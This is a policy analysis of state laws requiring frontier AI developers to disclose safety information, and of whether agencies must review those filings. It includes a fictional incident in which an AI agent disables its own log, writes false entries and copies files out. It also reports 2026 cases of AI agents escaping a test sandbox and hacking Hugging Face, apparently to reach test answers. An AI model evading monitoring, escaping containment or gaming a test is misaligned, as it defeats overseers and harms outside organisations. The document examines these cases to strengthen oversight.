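# Passive Filing and Active Review of Mandated AI Safety Disclosures

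## What frontier developers must disclose, and what it means to review a disclosure

Mandated safety disclosure regulates the most powerful AI models, called frontier models, without licensing them or capping what they can do. Developers must write down how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, then publish that account or send it to a state agency. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York settled the final text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and Illinois followed with its own law that summer. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to two law-firm notes, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

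A law can require AI developers to disclose safety information without requiring any official to read it. Under passive filing, the company publishes a document or sends it to the government, and no official has to examine it. Under active review, officials must examine disclosures, on a schedule or as they arrive, and can question the filer, as the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) do with company reports. SB 53 mixes the two. It requires the receiving agency to review developers' incident reports, but does not require it to review anything else they disclose.

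### The companies and their filings

Disclosure duties depend on two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds.

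Nearly everything these companies must disclose concerns "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

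SB 53 creates four main kinds of disclosure. Developers publish two on their own websites and send the other two to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

| Disclosure | What it is | Who owes it, and when | Who can read it in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The developer's standing account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | Large developers; they review it at least yearly | Anyone |
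| Transparency report | A document about one new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, at or before release | Anyone |
| Critical safety incident report | Notice of an event in one of four legal categories | All frontier developers, within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, and officials who receive it from Cal OES or the Attorney General |
| Internal-use risk summary | A summary of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models in-house | Large developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know |

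The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its handling of models that might evade oversight inside the company. The company decides what to say on each topic. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage the risk. A framework can therefore cover all ten topics even if its thresholds are weak. New York asks for slightly more, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

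A transparency report can also contain little detail. A smaller frontier developer need only give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and any other steps they took to follow their own frameworks. They may include all this in a system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a new model.

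Developers may redact either document before publishing it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. Publishing a document also does not send it to any official. The reporting portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* takes only incident reports and internal-use summaries, so an official who wants to read a framework has to find it on the company's website.

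Incident reports cover a narrow range of events. Three of the four categories require actual harm: death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with model weights, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The deadline for the incident report itself is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

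The internal-use summary fills a gap left by the transparency report. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party, so a company can use a powerful model in-house for months without having to publish a report on it. The summary is the only regular disclosure the state receives about such a model. It is also the least defined of the four disclosures, because California listed required contents only for the other three.

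Both filings that go to Cal OES are confidential. Journalists and researchers cannot use the California Public Records Act to obtain them, and New York exempts the same two filings from its own records law. The California legislature sensibly reasoned that such documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. But if Cal OES ignores an internal-use summary, almost nobody outside the company will ever read it, whereas rival labs, academics and reporters can still scrutinise a published framework. Even other government bodies have no clear way to obtain the summaries, because SB 53 authorises officials to pass on incident reports and whistleblower reports but does not mention summaries. New York's law does allow its office to share the summaries with other government bodies.

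This secrecy came late in the drafting, which began with a much tougher bill. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener carried in 2024, would have created a state board for frontier models, made developers hire third-party auditors and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public false comfort and that regulation should rest on evidence. He then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published that June, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their systems and independent mechanisms check their safety claims. In July 2025, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener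 Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding SB 53 into a transparency law based on that advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. By then, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded, amendments had dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030 and moved internal-use assessments from public disclosure to confidential summaries. These changes weakened verification more than disclosure, removing the auditor and the public as readers and leaving Cal OES.

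### The steps of review

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing laws like SB 53, describes the intended division of labour, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. An agency handles a disclosure in up to five separate steps: receipt, completeness check, substantive review, verification and action. It can stop after any of them.

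An invented filing shows the difference. Suppose that Northfield, a fictional large developer, sends Cal OES this incident report, which arrives on 30 March:

> *Date of incident:* 3 March.
> *Why it qualifies:* An AI agent deceived our monitoring.
> *What happened:* An agent running on one of our frontier models switched off the log of its own actions and wrote false entries in its place. Our engineers restored the log eleven days later. No harm resulted.
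> *Associated with internal use:* (blank)

At receipt, the agency learns that Northfield sent an incident report on 30 March. A web portal can record this automatically. The record has some value because the agency can use it to notice missing filings, such as Northfield's internal-use summary for the previous quarter.

The completeness check compares the report with the four items that SB 53 requires, listed in the form above. A clerk with a checklist would notice the blank and send the form back, but could not tell whether the report was on time. The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovered the incident, and the required items include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. Twenty-seven days have passed since 3 March, but without the discovery date the clerk cannot tell whether that is a breach.

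Substantive review needs someone to read the disclosure and think about it. If the engineers restored the log on 14 March, they presumably knew about the problem by then, so the deadline was 29 March and Northfield missed it by a day. That delay matters much less than the sentence "No harm resulted". For eleven days the company had no reliable record of what the agent was doing, so a reader would ask how it knows. The reader might also open Northfield's published framework and find a promise that staff check agent logs every day, which is hard to reconcile with an eleven-day gap. And the stated reason covers only part of the legal test. Deception counts as a critical safety incident only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so Northfield seems to have concluded that this episode did, and has not explained why. None of this proves that the report is false, but it gives the reader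 a short list of questions for the company.

Suppose Northfield replies that its engineers checked the network traffic for those eleven days and found nothing unusual. An official who accepts the answer has finished a substantive review. Verification means going to evidence other than the company's word, by obtaining the traffic records, having an outside evaluator examine them, or interviewing the engineer who restored the log. The records might show that on 9 March the agent copied a batch of files to an outside server. Even a careful reading of the report and the reply could not have revealed this, since both were consistent with it. Northfield also holds the evidence, so the agency needs either a legal power to demand it or the company's cooperation.

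Cal OES then has to decide what to do. It could ask for an amended report, which SB 53 allows developers to file. It could refer the matter to the Attorney General, who alone can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A penalty for the "no harm" sentence would be far from certain, because the ban on materially false or misleading statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The agency could also close the file, which still counts as an action if an official weighed the answers and can give a reason.

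If Northfield had sent an internal-use summary instead, the clerk's checklist would have been useless, because the law doesn't specify what such a summary must contain. Unless someone reads a summary for substance, the agency learns only that it arrived.

### Three different failures

When a disclosure law falls short, people tend to say the regulator "missed" something. This can refer to three different failures, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

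Cal OES may have no report to review, either because a developer broke the law by not filing one or because the law didn't require one. In 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's position was that the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under that interpretation, OpenAI did not have to file a report. Penalties help when a company hides an incident, but covering a case like this one requires a wider definition of a reportable incident. The state has begun to move in that direction. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for broader incident reporting and mandatory independent testing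 and verification, though these are not yet law.

An agency can also receive a filing and never read it. The filing may even pass a completeness check, and an agency that counts these checks as reviews can truthfully report that it has reviewed everything. Tougher penalties for developers would not fix this, since the developer complied with the law. The government would need a duty to read filings, and staff with the time and knowledge to do it.

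An official may also read the filing and see the problem, but the agency still does not act. It may lack the power to demand an answer, the evidence to contradict one, or the will to confront the developer. Having more people read the filing would not solve any of these problems.

All three cases look the same to anyone outside government, because the filings are confidential and no visible response follows. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information on critical safety incidents. The report will cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it would leave out any incident report that nobody had opened.

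## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require agencies to do with the filings

All three state laws require officials to review the critical safety incident reports that developers submit. None of them expressly requires anyone in government to review a framework, a transparency report or an internal-use risk summary, even if a developer sends the summary to the state. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the law, which could pay for staff to read these documents. Illinois also requires those developers to hire an independent auditor.

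### California

Under section 22757.13(d) of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), Cal OES "shall review" incident reports from frontier developers and "may review" those from members of the public. The state's Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53's disclosure rules, defines "shall" as mandatory and "may" as permissive, and legislators presumably intended the difference, since they used both words in one sentence. If a developer and one of its customers file conflicting reports of the same episode, Cal OES has to review the developer's report but may ignore the customer's, even though the customer's could show that the developer is wrong.

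The neighbouring sections do not add to this duty. Section 22757.12, which creates the framework, the transparency report and the internal-use summary, places obligations only on developers. Section 22757.13 restricts which Cal OES staff may read a summary but does not require any of them to read it.

Section 22757.14 gives yearly tasks to two other bodies, and neither task involves reading developers' filings. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list does not include "critical safety incident", the definition that determines what developers have to report and that California found too narrow to cover the Hugging Face hack. The Attorney General must report on the whistleblower complaints that the office has reviewed, but the section does not require the office to review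 them.

The best argument for an implied duty to review filings is weak. It rests on section 22757.15, which lets the Attorney General sue a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" or breaks its own framework. Nobody could detect either violation without reading the framework, so the power to sue may imply a duty to read it. But prosecutors enforce many laws by waiting for complaints, and the section leaves the decision to sue to the Attorney General. The civil penalty also applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that breaks the law by never reporting an incident doesn't face it.

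SB 53 itself provided no money for this work, though the state budget still can. The official summary printed with the act is marked "Appropriation: no". The act's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, takes effect only once the legislature pays for it. The duty to review incident reports has no such condition, so Cal OES must review them even if no one funds the staff to do it.

One provision of California's law could leave Cal OES with no reports to review. The agency may designate a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute for California's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state one. The federal rule does not have to require developers to send reports to California, and Cal OES's review duty covers reports that developers "submitted". New York's law avoids this problem by requiring developers who take the federal route to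 send the state a copy of each report at the same time.

The act gives Cal OES rulemaking power only to make and revoke such designations. If Cal OES wanted developers to send it their frameworks or use a standard form for summaries, it would have to ask them to do so voluntarily or find authority in another law.

### New York

New York copied California's review clause almost word for word but set up a very different institution to receive the filings. Under the RAISE Act, they go to an office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), the bill containing the final text, says the office reports to the head of DFS and "is tasked with implementation of this article". It is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Governor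 Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November, DIGIT had opened registration for large developers, and the state's Attorney General had set up a separate unit to enforce the act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes).

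The reporting section (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026) requires the office to review incident reports from developers and allows it to review those from the public. It does not expressly require any other review. The section on frameworks and transparency reports (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026) gives the office no role. As in California, companies publish those documents on their own websites.

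Two smaller provisions bring New York closer to requiring someone to read the internal-use summaries. A California developer can choose its own schedule, but a New York developer must request any alternative to the three-month schedule and get the office's agreement, so an official must at least decide how often the summaries should come. The office must also "consider transmitting" incident reports and summaries to the Attorney General, "as appropriate". A determined lawyer could argue that this implies a duty to read the summaries, since an official can hardly consider whether to send one without knowing what is in it. No clause in the California or Illinois acts supports that argument as well. Still, "as appropriate" gives the office wide discretion, and an official could adopt a policy of forwarding only summaries that a developer had flagged as serious.

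New York's 72-hour period for reporting incidents also starts at a different point from California's. It runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. If Northfield, the fictional company whose agent switched off its own log, knew enough on 14 March, its New York report would be due on 17 March, twelve days before its California one. New York's officials would receive the report sooner but would have no deadline for reading it.

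#### Registration and fees

Before operating a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The two-year limit applies to the developer's renewal and does not set how often the regulator must review the company. The statement has very little to do with safety. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists its contents as the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contact people.

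The main contact person is responsible for "receiving inquiries" about the act from the office and other government bodies, so an official with a question about a framework will know whom to call. The clause requires the company to receive inquiries but not to answer them. The SEC's comment letters work because the company is expected to reply, but the New York statute creates no such expectation if an official asks Northfield how it knows that no harm resulted. The office could perhaps require answers through the statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". The listed items all concern identity and ownership, however, and no one has tested whether that phrase would support questions about safety.

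The funding clause is New York's main improvement on California's law. DFS charges large developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. The legislature did not define the shares, so DFS could presumably divide the costs equally or by company size. If, hypothetically, the office cost $3 million a year and six companies split it equally, each would pay $500,000, which is at most 0.1% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it. The developers' ability to pay will therefore not limit how many people New York can hire to read the filings.

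The limit is more likely to come from the purpose of the charge. DFS may recover the costs of administering "the obligations imposed by this article", and a developer could object that no clause requires the office to study frameworks. DFS could reasonably reply that the act requires developers to publish and follow frameworks, and that checking compliance is an ordinary part of administering those obligations. But the charge would be easier to defend if the statute explicitly required DFS to review the frameworks.

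News coverage has made the office sound more active than the final text requires. When Hochul signed the original bill, GovTech reported that the new office "will assess large frontier developers and issue reports annually", which suggests that the office evaluates the companies. Under the final act, developers assess catastrophic risk themselves, and DFS assesses only the fees.

#### The power to write rules

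DIGIT can change much of this without new legislation. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) authorises it to adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". The section also lets DIGIT consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as sending frameworks to DIGIT, if they would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could therefore require every large developer to submit its framework and every revision.

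Such a rule would require developers to send their frameworks to DIGIT instead of posting them on a website, but it would not require anyone to read them. DIGIT could go further and adopt deadlines for its own work, such as reviewing each incident report within a set number of days, though nothing forces it to take either step. Courts generally hold agencies to the rules they have formally adopted, so deadlines would make the statute's vague duty easier to enforce.

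### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes it as the third part of what looks like a deliberately coordinated set with the California and New York laws. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, supports that description because it repeats the same definitions and most of the same duties, including the clause that requires review of incident reports from developers but only permits review of those from the public.

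In Illinois, developers must send each incident report to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS) and the state's Attorney General, and both "shall review" it. In California, the official who can sue over a misleading report sees it only if Cal OES decides to pass it on, and in New York the office that receives the report only has to consider passing it on. In Illinois, that official gets a copy within 72 hours and must review it. However, each office may assume the other is reading the report carefully, since a quick look by both would satisfy the text of the law.

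Developers send internal-use summaries only to IEMA-OHS, and the Illinois act does not require the agency to review them. The summaries are due every three months unless the agency agrees to a different schedule, as in New York.

The act also requires large developers to publish the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format makes it easier for researchers or officials to use a script to compare one company's claims across several models, but the act does not name anyone who must verify the claims.

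From 2028 each large developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. No other US jurisdiction requires this, according to Dunne. The legislature chose the auditor to read the documents that no agency has to read, and the auditor sees them unredacted. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a redacted copy on a public website and sends the same copy to IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General. They may ask for access to the report, but the developer may still make the permitted redactions. The report must describe any material departures from the rules, but neither office has a duty to review it or respond, even if the auditor finds that a company ignored its own framework.

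The funding works much as in New York. From 1 January 2027, large developers file a disclosure statement with IEMA-OHS, renew it every year and pay a pro rata share of the estimated cost of running the act, plus any shortfall from earlier years. The shortfall clause helps because the agency can recover the difference if it underestimates its workload in the first year. But developers pay the fees to IEMA-OHS, and the act does not specify whether any of the money reaches the Attorney General, who has the same duty to review incident reports.

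Illinois is stricter than New York about who else may see the filings. The Attorney General and IEMA-OHS may share incident reports with the state legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The sharing clause does not mention internal-use summaries, and Illinois's Freedom of Information Act exempts both kinds of filing from disclosure. California's sharing list is nearly identical, and neither list clearly includes a regulator in another state.

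New York's broader power to share filings does not have this gap. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. This could let more capable readers see a filing, which matters if one state builds a strong technical team and the others do not. The exchange would be lopsided, because New York could send its summaries to Cal OES, but it is unclear whether Cal OES could send its own back.

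### The three laws compared

No statute sets a deadline for the agency's review, so the deadlines in this table apply to developers. The duties in the New York and Illinois entries start on 1 January 2027 unless the table gives a later date.

| Disclosure | Recipient | Duty to review | Deadline for the developer | Funding source | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California:** framework and transparency report | None; developer's website | None | Framework reviewed yearly; report due by release | None in SB 53 | The documents themselves |
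| **California:** incident report | Cal OES | Yes | 15 days from discovery | None in SB 53 | Yearly aggregated report to lawmakers from 2027, covering reviewed incidents only |
| **California:** internal-use summary | Cal OES | None | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | None in SB 53 | None |
| **New York:** framework and transparency report | None; developer's website | None | As in California | Charges on large developers | The documents themselves |
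| **New York:** incident report | DFS office | Yes | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Charges on large developers | Yearly report to lawmakers from 2028, covering reviewed incidents and anything else the office finds relevant |
| **New York:** internal-use summary | DFS office | None express; office must consider forwarding to the Attorney General | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Charges on large developers | None required |
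| **New York:** disclosure statement | DFS office | None | Every two years, or on a material change | Charges on large developers | List of filers |
| **Illinois:** framework and transparency report | None; developer's website | None | As in California; frameworks from 2028 | Fees on large developers | The documents themselves |
| **Illinois:** incident report | IEMA-OHS and Attorney General | Yes, for both | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Fees paid to IEMA-OHS | Yearly report to lawmakers from 2029, similar to New York's |
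| **Illinois:** internal-use summary | IEMA-OHS | None | Every three months, or a schedule the agency accepts | Fees on large developers | None required |
| **Illinois:** audit report | IEMA-OHS and Attorney General, redacted | None | Yearly from 2028; sent within 30 days of receipt | Developer pays the auditor | Summary and redacted report |
| **Illinois:** disclosure statement | IEMA-OHS | None | Yearly, or on a material change | Fees on large developers | List of filers |

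The yearly reports in New York and Illinois must also include any changes to the law that the agency recommends. An official who notices a gap in the incident definition therefore has a regular occasion to tell legislators about it. SB 53 does not assign Cal OES the task of recommending changes.

### What a court could enforce

All three states require an agency to review developers' incident reports. But none of the laws defines "review", sets a deadline for it or requires officials to make a written record afterwards. This leaves open whether anyone could make an agency act if it left a report unopened for a year.

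Federal courts have given the clearest answer to questions of this kind. Their cases interpret the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, so they do not bind a state court deciding what Cal OES must do, but they do show what makes the question difficult.

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued the federal Bureau of Land Management for letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that might later become protected wilderness. A statute required the bureau to keep the land suitable for that protection. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a court can compel an agency to act only when the agency has failed to take a discrete action that the law requires. The statute required a result but let the bureau choose how to achieve it, and the justices did not want judges supervising the daily management of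 public land.

A duty to review incident reports meets this test better than the duty to protect wilderness did. Reading a report is a discrete act, and the word "shall" makes it required. A general complaint that New York's office had handled "implementation" poorly would probably fail for the same reason the wilderness claim did.

The missing deadline causes more trouble. Without a statutory date that a court can check, the challenger has to prove that the agency's delay was unreasonable. Federal courts usually weigh the factors listed in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), which include whether human health and welfare are at stake and what other work the agency would have to postpone. The first factor would favor a challenger if the unread report described a model evading its developer's controls, but the second would strongly favor an emergency agency in the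 middle of a wildfire season.

*Norton* also explains why winning might not achieve much. The Court gave the example of a statute that ordered the Federal Communications Commission to issue certain regulations within six months. A judge could order the commission to issue them promptly but could not dictate their contents. By the same reasoning, a judge could order an official to review Northfield's report but could not specify the questions. The official could comply by spending ten minutes on it and writing "reviewed, no further action", without getting any further explanation for the eleven days of missing logs.

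The challenger would also have difficulty contesting a decision to take no further action. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop the use of drugs that it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce, because such decisions involve judgments about evidence, resources and priorities that an agency is better placed to make. A legislature can overcome the presumption by giving the agency guidelines for when to enforce, but none of the three AI laws specifies what an agency must do after reading a worrying report. The California law provides only that Cal OES "may" share it with other officials. A court might therefore help a challenger if nobody had read a report, but rarely if an official had read it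 and taken no further action.

California law produces a similar result through the writ of mandate, a court order that compels a public body to perform a duty. Under section 1085 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, courts issue the writ for acts that the law specifically requires, and the petitioner must generally show a clear duty that the official has no choice but to perform. Where the official does have discretion, a court can order them to exercise it but ordinarily can't order a particular result. Opening and considering an incident report seems to be compulsory, while how closely to examine it is left to the official's discretion.

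In *Klostermann v. Cuomo* (1984), New York's highest court reasoned that a duty can be mandatory even when officials have discretion over how to carry it out. Former psychiatric patients had sued after the state discharged them into homelessness. State law required written plans for patients leaving its hospitals, and the court allowed the case to proceed. A New York judge could apply the same reasoning to the office's incident reviews. Illinois courts can also order officials to perform a clear duty while leaving matters of judgment to them.

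A challenger could try to raise the standard by arguing that "review" must mean more than logging a report's arrival, since otherwise the word would add almost nothing. The California legislature directed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. One of those purposes appears in the act's findings, which state that timely incident reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. Assessing a report requires more than logging it. New York's legislature adopted the same finding but omitted assessing and responding, leaving only "monitor effectively". A challenger there would have less statutory support than one in California, even though New York's office is better funded.

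Someone must first bring the case. The developer knows it filed a report but has little reason to demand scrutiny of it. California's Attorney General usually represents state agencies in court and is an unlikely opponent of Cal OES. That leaves outsiders, such as a safety group or a newspaper. California's courts are fairly open to such challengers and can relax the usual requirement of a personal stake when a petitioner seeks to enforce a public duty, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Save the Plastic Bag Coalition v. City of Manhattan Beach* (2011). New York's courts generally require a challenger to show harm different from that suffered by the public at large. New York and Illinois also declined to create a private right to sue over violations of their AI laws. An agency's lawyers would surely cite those clauses, although they seem aimed at suits against developers and a petition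 to make an agency do its job would rest on older law.

The outsider also has to know that an unread report exists, and the reports are confidential. If developers had publicly acknowledged filing five incident reports in California and Cal OES's yearly report covered three, an outsider would have good reason to ask about the other two. Requesting the agency's receipt log might also work, because SB 53 exempts the incident reports from the Public Records Act but does not mention a log of when they arrived. Cal OES could still claim another exemption, and the outsider might then need one lawsuit to obtain the log and another to have the reports read.

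## California in 2026: what was filed, who read it and what was missed

Only California's law was in force during 2026, so the little practical evidence of what officials do with these filings comes from its first year. Cal OES asked for two people to run the system, and there is no public count of what developers have sent in. When AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked another company in July, the agency took the position that OpenAI did not have to report it. A watchdog group compared one developer's framework with that developer's conduct, but the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating the group's allegation.

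### Money and staff

SB 53 included no funding, so the administration requested money in the budget for the year starting on 1 July 2026, six months after developers' duties began. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), for a 5 March hearing, lists the requests for Cal OES and the Attorney General's Department of Justice. The California State Assembly's *Agenda Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5 on State Administration* (2026), from late April, includes the Department of Technology's request.

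| Agency | New positions | Money requested | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 2 | $618,000 a year | Set up channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| Department of Justice | 8 | $2.2 million in the first year, then $2.1 million a year | Implement SB 53 |
| Department of Technology | 1 | Ongoing funding for one manager, plus $360,000 once for temporary staff or consultants | Meet the law's deadlines and build in-house expertise |

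According to the request, the Cal OES money is for a way to submit documents, which covers only receipt, the first of the five steps in handling a disclosure. The two employees may well read the documents too, since SB 53 requires the agency to review developers' incident reports and the portal shouldn't need two people forever. But reading is not part of the work described in the request, so a budget office looking for savings could later fairly ask why the two employees were still needed once the portal was finished.

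Legislators also passed SB 53 without an estimate of what it would cost Cal OES, because late amendments meant the earlier analysis had left out those costs. The Senate committee's staff found most of that year's requests roughly in line with the estimates made while the bills were under debate, but the Cal OES request for SB 53 was an exception.

The amounts are tiny for an agency of this size. Cal OES had a proposed budget of $3 billion and 1,914 positions, so SB 53 would take up about one position in a thousand. The same agenda proposed three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets during evacuations. That work is reasonable and covers many cities, but the comparison gives some idea of how frontier AI ranked among the agency's priorities.

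Most of the proposed staff would work for the Attorney General, whose Department of Justice asked for four times as many positions as Cal OES. The Attorney General can sue over a bad filing but has no duty to read filings, and the department's lawyers do not receive the confidential ones directly.

These were requests, and the agencies may have received less. In March, Senate staff recommended holding the Cal OES and Justice items open, which postponed the decision.

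The Department of Technology came closest to requesting specialist staff. It asked for an "Information Technology Manager II", a general civil-service grade, and the $360,000 could buy a few months of outside expertise. But the department advises on the law's definitions and does not receive filings, so a specialist hired there would have no reason to read a summary.

Two people could probably handle the volume of filings at Cal OES. If all five to eight companies in Brookings' estimate sent a summary every three months, the agency would receive 20 to 32 a year. Judging them is harder. The filings go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the Cal OES unit that shares warnings about cyberattacks and coordinates the response to them. Its analysts should be good at questioning a company about a network intrusion, but it is less clear that they could tell whether a company had properly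 tested a model for its ability to help build a biological weapon, or for a tendency to deceive its developer.

A separate law also requires the center to produce, by January 2027, a guide to sharing information about AI-related cyber threats. The Department of Technology's security office was supposed to help, but it warned that its existing staff could not both work on the guide and monitor the growing AI risk to the state, according to an April agenda from the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026).

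### What arrived

Cal OES has a working portal, but its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which links to the portal, gives no figures for filings received. At a joint hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether any reports had come in through the portal. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director of homeland security at Cal OES, replied that the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He gave no number, and the discussion moved on to whether the threshold was right.

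That answer leaves open whether Cal OES had received no incident reports or had received some and did not want to discuss them. The total alone would have revealed little, although with so few companies covered, even a total of one might have led people to guess whose report it was.

Snow also didn't give a figure for internal-use summaries. Two full quarters had passed before the hearing, so five to eight companies filing every three months would have sent 10 to 16 summaries. The true figure could be much lower even if every company followed the law, because a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and only has to summarize the assessments it has made.

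Snow said the agency meant to use the summaries to help the center spot patterns of risk that "threat actors may seek to exploit". That use is natural for a cybersecurity unit, but it is narrower than the purpose of the filing, because a company's own models may pose a danger without any outside attacker. Snow told the same hearing that the summer's incidents had involved no attacker.

More than seven months after the law took effect, Cal OES was still writing standard procedures for which agencies to involve when someone reported an extreme AI event, and what those agencies could do. It had also started briefing developers on their reporting obligations, but Snow said those briefings began after the summer's incidents. He didn't mention any staff hired to assess filings.

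Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that had analyzed the bill, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Frameworks and transparency reports are public, so that part of compliance is easy to check. Her concern was reasonable for the confidential filings, because she could not tell whether companies were sending them, and the official whose agency received them did not clarify the matter.

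### The Hugging Face hack

In July OpenAI tested how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and ran them in an environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they had worked out that the test answers might be stored there. The California State Assembly's background paper for the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

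Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source. Nobody was hurt, and John Lindsay, OpenAI's witness at the hearing, testified that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

Other cases soon came out. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three in which its models had entered real organizations' systems after a testing partner mistakenly left an internet connection open. Meta also disclosed an incident. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that Reuters then tied OpenAI to a May episode in which agents hijacked a German website, and that OpenAI had not made the episode public.

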